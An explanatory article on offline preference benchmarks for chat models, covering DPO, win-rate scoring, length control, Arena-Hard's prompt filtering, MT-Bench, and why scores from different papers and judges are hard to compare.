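# Offline preference benchmarks and what they can show about live conversation

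## Basic terms for offline preference tests and live conversation

An offline preference benchmark scores a language model on fixed prompts, conversations or pairs of responses, without a live user. The best-known suites are AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Each gives every model the same list of user messages, and a judge model (a language model used in place of a human judge) compares or grades the responses. Researchers mainly use the scores to decide which way of training a chat assistant works better.

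People use chat assistants differently. They ask for something, read the reply, correct it, add a detail they forgot, and ask again. A benchmark score may or may not predict how well a model handles such an exchange. The question is easy to confuse, partly because people who train models and people who test them mean different things by "offline".

### From preference pairs to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and therefore to each possible response to a prompt. Training on web text makes it good at continuing web text, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. Preference optimisation is a later round of training that makes the responses people or judges prefer more likely than the ones they reject. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt with the preferred one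 marked. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such pairs are often easier to collect than expert answers. For example, many people who can't write a good summary can still pick the better of two.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses got higher scores from the reward model. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

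The link between preferences and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. Researchers fit the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. The reinforcement-learning stage then maximises expected reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage.

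Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution of the penalised problem: the best possible model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that equation round expresses the reward in terms of the model,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

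The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

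Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The quantity $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how far training has moved the log-probability of a response from its value under the reference model. The loss falls as training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by more than that of the rejected one, each measured from its starting value. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both values of $g$ are zero and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight in each update.

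The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, if the rejected one's probability falls faster. Although $x$ can contain a whole earlier conversation, $y$ is a single response, and no term in the formula refers to what the user says next. A DPO-trained model can still be good at conversation, since the people who labelled the pairs may have favoured responses that move a conversation along, but any foresight it gains from this training has to come from their labels.

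### Why the score is a win rate

A program can easily check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but chat responses are much harder to check. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) uses the question "What are you doing tonight?" to explain why counting words shared with a reference answer works badly for chat. The question has many good answers that share almost no words. Evaluators therefore use the same format as the training data, putting two responses side by side and asking a judge which is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested model's response to the baseline's. In Ouyang and colleagues' main result, human labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

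There is also a theoretical case for win rates. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, asked what an evaluation must look like if it uses nothing beyond preference data. They imposed two conditions. The score has to go up when the probability of the judge preferring the response goes up, and it has to weight prompts, responses and baseline responses by how often each occurs. They proved that only one family of scores meets both conditions:

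$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{baseline}}\big[\,h\big(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big],$$

with $h$ any strictly increasing function. When $h$ leaves its input unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. They also showed that an improvement in the DPO loss need not improve the win rate, which is a good reason to measure the win rate separately instead of trusting the training curve.

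The evaluator chooses the distribution of prompts $x$, and the theorem does not require those prompts to resemble the situations a model helps create during a real conversation. It also does not require win rates to compare single replies. Roller and colleagues describe a method called ACUTE-Eval, in which people first hold conversations with each system and other people then choose between two complete dialogues. This also produces a win rate, but one based on conversations with live users. Offline benchmarks differ from live conversation in the material they compare, so one can accept win rates as the right unit and still doubt that material.

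### Two meanings of "offline"

In training, "offline" describes where the responses come from. Offline DPO uses a stored set of preference pairs that developers collect once, before training begins. In online training, the current version of the model keeps writing new responses, a judge labels them, and the model learns from the labeled responses.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared training that was offline, online and in between. A copy of the model writes the training responses, and this copy is refreshed every $s$ training updates. At $s = 1$ training is fully online. At $s = \infty$ the copy never changes and training is offline, and values such as 5 or 10 lie in between. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, at several settings and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.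 With GPT-4-1106 as judge, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (an estimate of the win rate if both responses had the same length) was 27.3% for the starting model, 53.2% after offline DPO and 83.1% after online DPO. Refreshing the copy only every ten updates still gave 81.6%. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that iterative DPO, which regenerates its data in rounds, consistently beats the offline version by win rate, but it requires generating and labelling new responses each round.

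In testing, "offline" means that no live user takes part. All of Lanchantin and colleagues' benchmark figures are offline in this sense, including the 83.1% for the model they trained online. Their online training did not involve live users either. The prompts were opening messages from WildChat, a stored collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and a reward model graded the replies. Nobody responded to the model's replies in training or testing, so "trained online" is not evidence that the model practised conversation. Conversely, a model that learned only from stored pairs can still be tested with real users.

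### Fixed histories and interactive tests

For testing, the useful distinction is whether the model's reply can change what the user says next. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of work on multi-turn conversation, state it formally. Write $q_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ for the model's reply. A trajectory is the whole sequence

$$\tau = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \ldots, q_T, r_T),$$

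and the history $h_t = (q_1, r_1, \ldots, q_t)$ is everything up to the message that the model must now answer. A fixed-history test is a set of pairs $\{(h_t, y_t)\}$, each consisting of a history and a target. In a preference benchmark the target is typically a baseline response for the model to beat, not a correct answer. In an interactive test the next user message comes from a distribution that depends on the reply,

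$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t),$$

and the score belongs to the trajectory as a whole. The other party can be a person or a simulated user, meaning a language model that writes the user's side.

A couple with 600 euros to spend might ask an assistant to plan three nights in Lisbon without mentioning their budget. Model A immediately replies with an attractive itinerary built around a hotel at 220 euros a night, so the hotel alone would cost 660 euros. Model B first asks how much they would like to spend.

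In a single-prompt benchmark, the judge sees the request and the two replies but doesn't know the budget. It might prefer the itinerary for being complete, or the question on general principle, but it can't tell from this information whether the question was worth asking.

Adding a second turn doesn't necessarily help, because a test with several turns is still fixed if the user's later messages were written before the model said anything. Suppose the test's designer wrote a follow-up in advance asking for a day trip to Sintra, and both models receive it. Model A adds the day trip to a holiday the couple can't afford. Model B had asked a question, and the follow-up doesn't answer it. Li and colleagues largely class MT-Bench and its descendants as fixed tests of this kind, writing that "the evaluation is still offline" even though the turns build on one another. MT-Bench fits the formal definition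 a little loosely, because the history before the second question includes the model's own first answer and so varies from model to model, but the user's messages stay the same. The judge's instructions for these two-turn comparisons, printed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), direct it to focus on the answer to the second question.

The test would also stay in the same category if a person replaced the judge model. Roller and colleagues describe a long-standing practice in which a person reads a conversation so far and picks the better of two next replies. They point out that such a test can miss that a system repeats itself from turn to turn.

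In an interactive test, the couple reply to each model. They answer Model B's question by giving their budget of 600 euros, so its plan can stay within that amount. They tell Model A that the hotel is much too expensive, and it has to start again if they continue the conversation. The tester can check the final plan against the budget and count the messages it took. Asking first may not be the better approach, since a model that immediately offers a cheap plan and states its assumption about the budget might reach a suitable plan in fewer messages. The trajectory provides evidence about which approach works better, whereas the judge of a single reply could only guess.

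*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one test close to this example. It simulates travellers who begin with a vague request and withhold their preferences. A traveller hints at a preference when the model asks about the relevant part of the trip, or after several turns without progress. At each step the model can talk to the traveller, search a database of flights and hotels, or commit to an answer. Across the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, answers matched everything the traveller wanted only 20% of the time on average, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. A fixed list of prompts could not have produced the second figure, though whether simulated travellers behave enough like real ones is a separate question.

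### What real-time deliberation requires

Real-time deliberation means deciding what to say, when to say it and how long to think while the conversation or environment goes on. It combines three abilities:

- revising a course of action as replies come in;
- choosing between answering, asking and waiting;
- fitting the length of thought to the time available.

A fixed-history test can measure a small part of a model's ability to revise its course. If the script has the couple announce their budget in the second message, a judge can check whether the model's next plan respects it. But the script can't include a reply to what the model itself does, so testing revision in the full sense requires an interactive test. Testing the choice between answering, asking and waiting also requires one, because the value of a question or a pause depends on what the user says afterwards.

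Testing whether a model can fit its thinking to the time available requires an interactive test with a clock. In an ordinary turn-based test, simulated or not, the environment doesn't change until the model has finished, so there is no penalty for an hour of reasoning. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem as making judgements that are both logical and timely while the surroundings change. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism for simple video games. The environment moves forward at a set interval and records an empty action if the model hasn't chosen one. A good player therefore acts quickly when delay would do harm and thinks longer when the gain outweighs the missed chances. If the interval is long enough, the time pressure disappears and the environment becomes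 an ordinary turn-based one.

For the couple, the clock might be the two minutes before a cheap fare expires. A model that reasons for three minutes before producing a perfect plan has failed them, but a transcript without timestamps would not show the delay.

Negotiation experiments suggest that success under a turn limit can be a poor guide to success under a real-time deadline. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest bargain over a job contract. With a limit of five to nine turns, 98% to 100% of the negotiations ended in a deal. With a limit of four to six minutes, announced once at the start, 4% did. Telling the agents at every turn how much time remained raised that to 32%. The agents had no clock, so part of the failure was a lack of information. The experiment also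 counted only speaking time, at 150 words a minute, and not time spent reasoning. It is therefore evidence about pacing a conversation to a deadline, which is related to but distinct from fitting reasoning to the time available. Measuring the latter requires a rule for how much time passes in the environment while a model thinks. The environment can advance with actual delay (a Wall Clock) or with the number of tokens generated (a Token Clock). If it stops during thinking (a Paused Clock), thinking uses none of the available time.

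## How the standard suites turn answers into a score

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench use different messages, collect different kinds of verdict from the judge model, and combine those verdicts into a single score in different ways. These details determine how much a lead of a few points means and which kinds of request can affect the score.

### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, each a single message with no earlier conversation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the set represents what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford.

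The tested model answers all 805 instructions. The answers to beat come from a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads each instruction with both answers in random order and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, as a percentage:

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805}\sum_{x} f(z_m, z_b, x).$$

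Here $z_m$ is the tested model's answer to instruction $x$, $z_b$ is the baseline's answer, and $f$ is the judge's probability. If the judge returned 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three instructions, the win rate would be their average, 50%. A model that roughly equals the baseline on every instruction can therefore get the same score as one that is far better on half of them and far worse on the rest. The baseline compared with itself scores 50%. Swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%.

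The instructions are a small sample of what users might ask, so the score has a sampling error. If every verdict were a plain win or loss, the 95% margin for a model near 50% would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.035,$$

or about plus or minus 3.5 points. Graded probabilities vary less than all-or-nothing verdicts, so the real margin is usually a little smaller. The margin for the difference between two models is larger, about 4.9 points if their errors are independent. Both models answer the same instructions, though, so some of the error normally cancels. The calculation covers only the choice of instructions. A second training run, a fresh set of generated answers or a different judge would add variation of its own.

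### Removing the effect of length

Judges tend to favour longer answers, so a model can raise its plain win rate by writing more. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, devised by Dubois and colleagues. Their method leaves the answers unchanged and uses a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to estimate how strongly the judge's preferences are associated with length. The corrected score omits the length term from that sum.

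The regression predicts the judge's preference on instruction $x$ from three terms:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences across the test, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the result for this model. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, the tenth extra paragraph counts for much less than the first. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values let a model's advantage vary with that difficulty. For example, a baseline especially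 good at programming is harder to beat on programming questions.

Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8, the standardised length difference is 1.5 and the instruction term is zero. Since $\tanh(1.5)$ is about 0.905, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.905) = \sigma(0.924)$, about 72%. With the length term set to zero, it is $\sigma(0.2)$, about 55%, so most of the apparent lead over the baseline came from length. Doubling the length difference to 3 would raise the uncorrected prediction only to 73%, because $\tanh$ has almost levelled off. If the same model's answers were 1.5 standard deviations shorter than the baseline's, the uncorrected figure would be 37% and the corrected figure would still be 55%.

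A real test has 805 instructions with different lengths and difficulties, so the suite makes the corrected prediction for each one and averages the results:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big).$$

Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty values $\gamma_x$ once, from a regression across all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 in total. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. They also added a weak penalty on the length coefficient. Without it, a developer could cut off a model's bad answers, and the regression would attribute the losses to the answers' short length.

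The correction can be large. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's on average. The correction raised its score from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places on the March 2024 leaderboard. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, scored on the best of 16 attempts, wrote answers about 28% longer than the baseline's. Its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places.

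The length-controlled figure is an estimate from a fitted curve. If a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the data contain few comparisons at equal length, and the result depends heavily on the formula chosen for the curve. Dubois and colleagues also list as a limitation the assumption that one wants to compare answers as if they had the same length. That makes sense for two essays on the same subject, but less sense for the couple planning a trip to Lisbon, where one model produced a long itinerary and the other asked a one-line question about their budget. Making the question as long as the itinerary would turn it into a different reply, and probably a worse one.

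### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users send the same message to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reduced 200,000 of these prompts to 500. They first removed duplicates, non-English prompts and all multi-turn conversations, then used clustering software to sort the rest into 4,000 topics.

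GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics whose average was below five. More than 500 topics remained. They picked 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each.

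A prompt meets the specificity criterion if it requests a well-defined output "without leaving any ambiguity". A prompt could fail this criterion and still be included by meeting the other six, so the final set may contain some ambiguous requests, but the procedure makes them less likely. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored highly, while a topic on flirtatious text messages scored low. The couple's request for three nights in Lisbon leaves out the budget and needs little technical precision, so it would probably fail two criteria, which is enough to exclude it.

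Li and colleagues used the filter to find prompts that distinguish strong models from weaker ones. To check that it worked, they sampled 50 prompts at each quality score and compared pairs of models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The gap between the models became clearer as the quality score rose. But the filter has a serious drawback for studying conversation, because it favours prompts that a model can answer without asking the user anything. The earlier removal of multi-turn conversations also took out the records of what users did next.

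Scoring also uses a judge, as standard GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro, to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version. The judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then rates the pair of answers on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It rates each pair again in the opposite order, because an answer's position can affect the verdict. This gives 1,000 judgements per model, and a heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one.

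The suite turns the judgements into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that links preferences to hidden rewards in preference optimisation. Here the formula gives each model one hidden strength rather than giving each response its own reward. Because every comparison includes the baseline, a model's strength relative to the baseline is the log-odds of its weighted win rate. A win rate of 70% corresponds to $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Converting the strength back gives the win rate that papers quote.

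Arena-Hard estimates its margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of comparisons at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculating the scores. Li and colleagues did this 100 times when they compared benchmarks, and took 95% intervals from the spread of the results. As a rough guide, 500 win-or-loss verdicts with a win rate near 50% would give a margin of about 4.4 points. Treating all 1,000 judgements as independent would give 3.1 points, which is too small because two judgements of the same pair of answers are closely related.

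A second version of Arena-Hard, released in 2025, has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. Some later method papers have continued to use the original version, v0.1.

### MT-Bench and WildBench

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a second user message. There are ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, its designers wrote the questions by hand. In one of them, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks for a new version in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Because the follow-up is written before the model answers, it has to work after almost any first answer, as this one does.

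In the usual scoring method there is no baseline. The judge gives each of a model's answers a grade from 1 to 10, and the final score is the mean over both turns of all 80 questions:

$$\text{MT-Bench} = \frac{1}{160}\sum_{q=1}^{80}\sum_{t=1}^{2} s_{q,t},$$

where $s_{q,t}$ is the grade for turn $t$ of question $q$. *GATEAU* (2024), a paper about training on long texts, follows this procedure with GPT-4 as judge. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which presents a variant of DPO, keeps the ten-point scale but adapts the wording of the judge's instructions. Both turns have equal weight, so a model that gets 9 for its first answers and 7 for its second answers has the same score as one that gets 8 throughout. A reader interested in conversation needs the two averages separately.

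Good models also score close together on this scale. Li and colleagues measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals don't overlap, for 20 leading models of April 2024. It was 22.6% on MT-Bench, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% on Arena-Hard. Comparisons of training methods show the same compression. In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) report that DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 41.2%, but its MT-Bench score only from 8.1 to 8.2. They suspect that randomness in the grading explains some of the inconsistent MT-Bench results. MT-Bench can therefore be a poor way to find out which method handles a second turn better, even though it includes one.

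WildBench, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses real questions from WildChat instead of invented ones. If a task has earlier turns, the tested model receives the recorded history and writes only the final reply. The judge works through a checklist for that task, then grades the reply or compares it with a baseline model's.

For the Lisbon couple, a grader could use the checklist to check whether the plan stays within a budget stated earlier in the recording, but couldn't tell whether the tested model would have asked about the budget, because another assistant wrote the earlier replies.

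### Accuracy on stored pairs

Some preference tests don't require the model to write anything. Each item has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, all of them stored. The tested system assigns a reward to each response, and the item counts as correct if the preferred response gets the higher reward. For $N$ pairs the accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i}) > r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big],$$

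where the bracket contributes 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50%.

A reward model produces $r$ directly. A DPO-trained chat model has no separate reward output, but one can calculate an implicit reward from its probabilities, using the relation on which DPO rests:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The tester feeds each stored response through the trained model and the reference model, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each, and subtracts the reference model's total from the trained model's. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels when the two responses' rewards are compared, as it does in the DPO loss, and the positive constant $\beta$ can't change their order. SimPO, a widely used variant of DPO, has no reference model, and its implicit reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. A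 tester therefore has to know how a model was trained before scoring it on stored pairs.

A model can score high accuracy and still be unlikely to write the preferred responses. Suppose the log-probability of a preferred response is −120 under the reference model and −125 after training, while that of the rejected response goes from −80 to −95. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.5, so the pair counts as correct. Yet training has made the preferred response less likely, and the model remains far more likely to produce the rejected one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies the unintended fall in the probability of preferred responses, which researchers call the squeezing effect. Stored-pair accuracy can miss this fall because it depends only on which of the two rewards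 is higher.

Researchers often set aside part of a training dataset and use it for this kind of test. The accuracy then measures agreement with the source of the labels. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the labels come from people who chose between two possible replies in a conversation. In UltraFeedback, they come from GPT-4, which rated several language models' answers to each prompt. Luo and colleagues tracked accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs during training, alongside the loss on the held-out data, to see whether their method generalised beyond its training pairs.

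RewardBench is a collection of pairs of responses for comparing reward models. It reports accuracy in four categories (ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning) and averages them. RewardBench 2 is harder. A typical item has one good response and three bad ones, and the system must give the good response the highest reward, so guessing succeeds only 25% of the time. Its categories are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. In the ties category, several answers are equally correct, and the scoring accounts for this.

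Wang and colleagues tested the same models on three offline benchmarks, and RewardBench and RewardBench 2 didn't always rank the training methods the same way as AlpacaEval 2. With Gemma-2-9B, DPO beat SimPO by 81.0 to 79.2 on RewardBench and by 43.1 to 41.7 on RewardBench 2, but SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 72.6% against 68.8%. With Llama-3-8B, SimPO led on all three. The gaps for Gemma are small, but they illustrate the difference between recognising a better response, which the two RewardBench collections test, and writing one, which AlpacaEval 2 tests.

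### How method papers use the suites

A paper that proposes a new training method usually trains copies of a public model with the new method and several older ones, then compares the copies on one or more of these suites. In *RainbowPO*, a well-documented example, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) examined more than ten variants of DPO, identified how their formulas differ, and combined the changes that seemed to help.

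RainbowPO started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a separate reward model scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. Training on these pairs with the RainbowPO method raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.92% to 51.66%. Ordinary DPO on the same data reached 41.88%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the standard method and the data, and a little under ten points came from RainbowPO's additions.

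Zhao and colleagues added the changes one at a time:

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 41.88% | 42.29% |
| with rewards divided by response length | 44.27% | 42.37% |
| with a modified reference model | 47.45% | 45.89% |
| with a different warm-up schedule | 48.52% | 45.88% |
| with pairs weighted by uncertainty (the full RainbowPO) | 51.66% | 47.92% |

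The length-controlled scores have standard errors between 0.70 and 0.80 points. If the errors are independent, a difference between two rows needs to be a little over two points to be distinguishable from sampling noise. The change to the warm-up schedule, which controls how fast the learning rate rises at the start of training, made a smaller difference than that. The other additions each made a larger one, though division by length only barely exceeded the threshold. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 results to choose between components and settings, so the final score isn't an independent test of those choices.

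The score of 51.66% means that, at equal length, the judge should prefer the trained 8-billion-parameter model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's slightly more than half the time. Its standard error is 0.78, so the 95% interval runs from about 50.1% to 53.2%. The plain win rate was 47.92%, with a standard error of 1.49, so the model passed 50% only after the length correction. The test did not compare the two models on other instructions or in conversation. Zhao and colleagues name Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and other starting models as areas for further work.

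More recent papers typically report results on several suites. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench to test a form of DPO that gives more weight to the beginning of a response. It also includes standard tests of mathematics and reasoning, to check that the gains in preference scores hadn't weakened other abilities. Wang and colleagues used the same three preference suites and added RewardBench and RewardBench 2. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the three suites to test a method for deciding which stored training pairs to supplement with newly generated ones, and how much weight to give each kind.

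In 2026, Luo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO and with a modified optimiser designed to reduce the squeezing effect. The modification raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.08% to 13.90%, the Arena-Hard win rate from 19.0% to 23.1%, and the MT-Bench score from 5.49 to 5.79. Gains on all three are more reassuring than a gain on one, but the AlpacaEval 2 gain is tiny and hard to tell from luck without repeated training runs.

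Human evaluation in these papers can be offline too. Shao and colleagues asked four people to compare answers from their method and from DPO, using 200 comparisons for each of two suites. Their method won 116, tied 36 and lost 48 on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and won 107, tied 62 and lost 31 on Arena-Hard prompts. Counting a tie as half a win gives 67% on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard (the paper's text swaps these percentages). Human judgement makes the result more credible as a finding about preferences between finished answers.

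### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Scores reported under the same suite name can come from different tests, because researchers can change the judge, the baseline, the judge's instructions or the settings that control how the model generates text.

RainbowPO shows how much the judge can matter. Zhao and colleagues repeated their AlpacaEval 2 evaluation with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, and the final model's length-controlled win rate rose from 51.66% to 63.94% with no further training. The judges also disagreed about one component, the modified reference model. Removing it lowered the score by about one point with GPT-4 Turbo and raised it by 0.7 points with Llama. Both differences are small enough to be noise, but a paper that used only one judge could easily have presented its result as evidence for or against the component.

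The choice of baseline affects the score just as directly, because a win rate measures quality only relative to the baseline. Luo and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, then used GPT-5-mini to compare its summaries with two baselines. The trained model won 84.21% of comparisons against the model it started from, but only 34.78% against the summaries that people had preferred in the original dataset.

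Yang and colleagues changed both the judge and the baseline in AlpacaEval 2. They used GPT-4o-latest as the judge and GPT-4o-2024-05-13, instead of GPT-4 Turbo, as the baseline. On Llama-3.1-8B their method scored 43.21% after length control. Comparing that with RainbowPO's 51.66% can't show which method is better, because the starting model, judge and baseline all differ. On Arena-Hard they also reported a style-controlled win rate, which extends length control to features such as formatting. With style control, SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 8.9 points to 2.1. Readers therefore need to check which version of the score a paper quotes, as well as which model judged it.

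Even papers with similar set-ups can disagree about the starting point. Zhao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues all trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with the model's own answers as training data and the same reward model to rank them. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Paper | Before this training | After DPO | After the paper's new method |
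| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | 22.92% | 41.88% | 51.66% |
| Wang and colleagues | 26.0% | 41.2% | 51.2% |
| Shao and colleagues | 40.1% | 47.6% | 53.9% |

The final scores are within three points of one another, but the starting scores differ by 17. The apparent benefit of training is therefore almost 29 points in the first row and under 14 in the last. Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both name GPT-4 Turbo as their judge, so the choice of judge doesn't obviously explain the gap. A different version of the judge or different settings for generating answers might explain it. Whatever the cause, a reader can't compare the gain in one paper with the gain in another.

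Rerunning the older methods under one set-up is the best available remedy. Wang and colleagues did this for DPO and SimPO and printed the published results beside their own. For Llama-3-8B, SimPO scored 50.1% in their run and 53.7% in the original, while DPO scored 41.2% against a published 48.2%. They attribute the differences to the version of GPT used. Their own variant of SimPO scored 51.2%, which is higher than the rerun SimPO score but lower than the published one, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which score it is compared with.

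Changing the judge doesn't necessarily change the order of the models. Dubois and colleagues scored five models on the AlpacaEval instructions with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges. Mistral Large's win rate ranged from 28.2% to 45.5% depending on the judge, but all three judges put the five models in the same order. Those models were mostly far apart in ability. The variants in a method paper often differ by only one or two points, so much smaller differences between judges can change their order.

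## What agreement with human votes shows and how scores can mislead

Offline suites are popular largely because they are cheap. Li and colleagues, who built Arena-Hard, put the cost of scoring one model at about $10 on AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench and $20 on Arena-Hard. Human evaluation is much slower. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues asked graduate students to compare pairs of answers and check the facts, which took three to five minutes per pair. At that speed, one person would need 25 to 42 hours to judge one model on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, and a method paper may have a dozen variants to compare. The fixed prompts also let other research groups repeat the test.

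The main evidence that the judge model's verdicts are related to what people like is that the suites rank models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena users do. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard", meaning that it is probably biased in its own ways but is the largest public record of human preferences between models.

### How the Arena collects its votes

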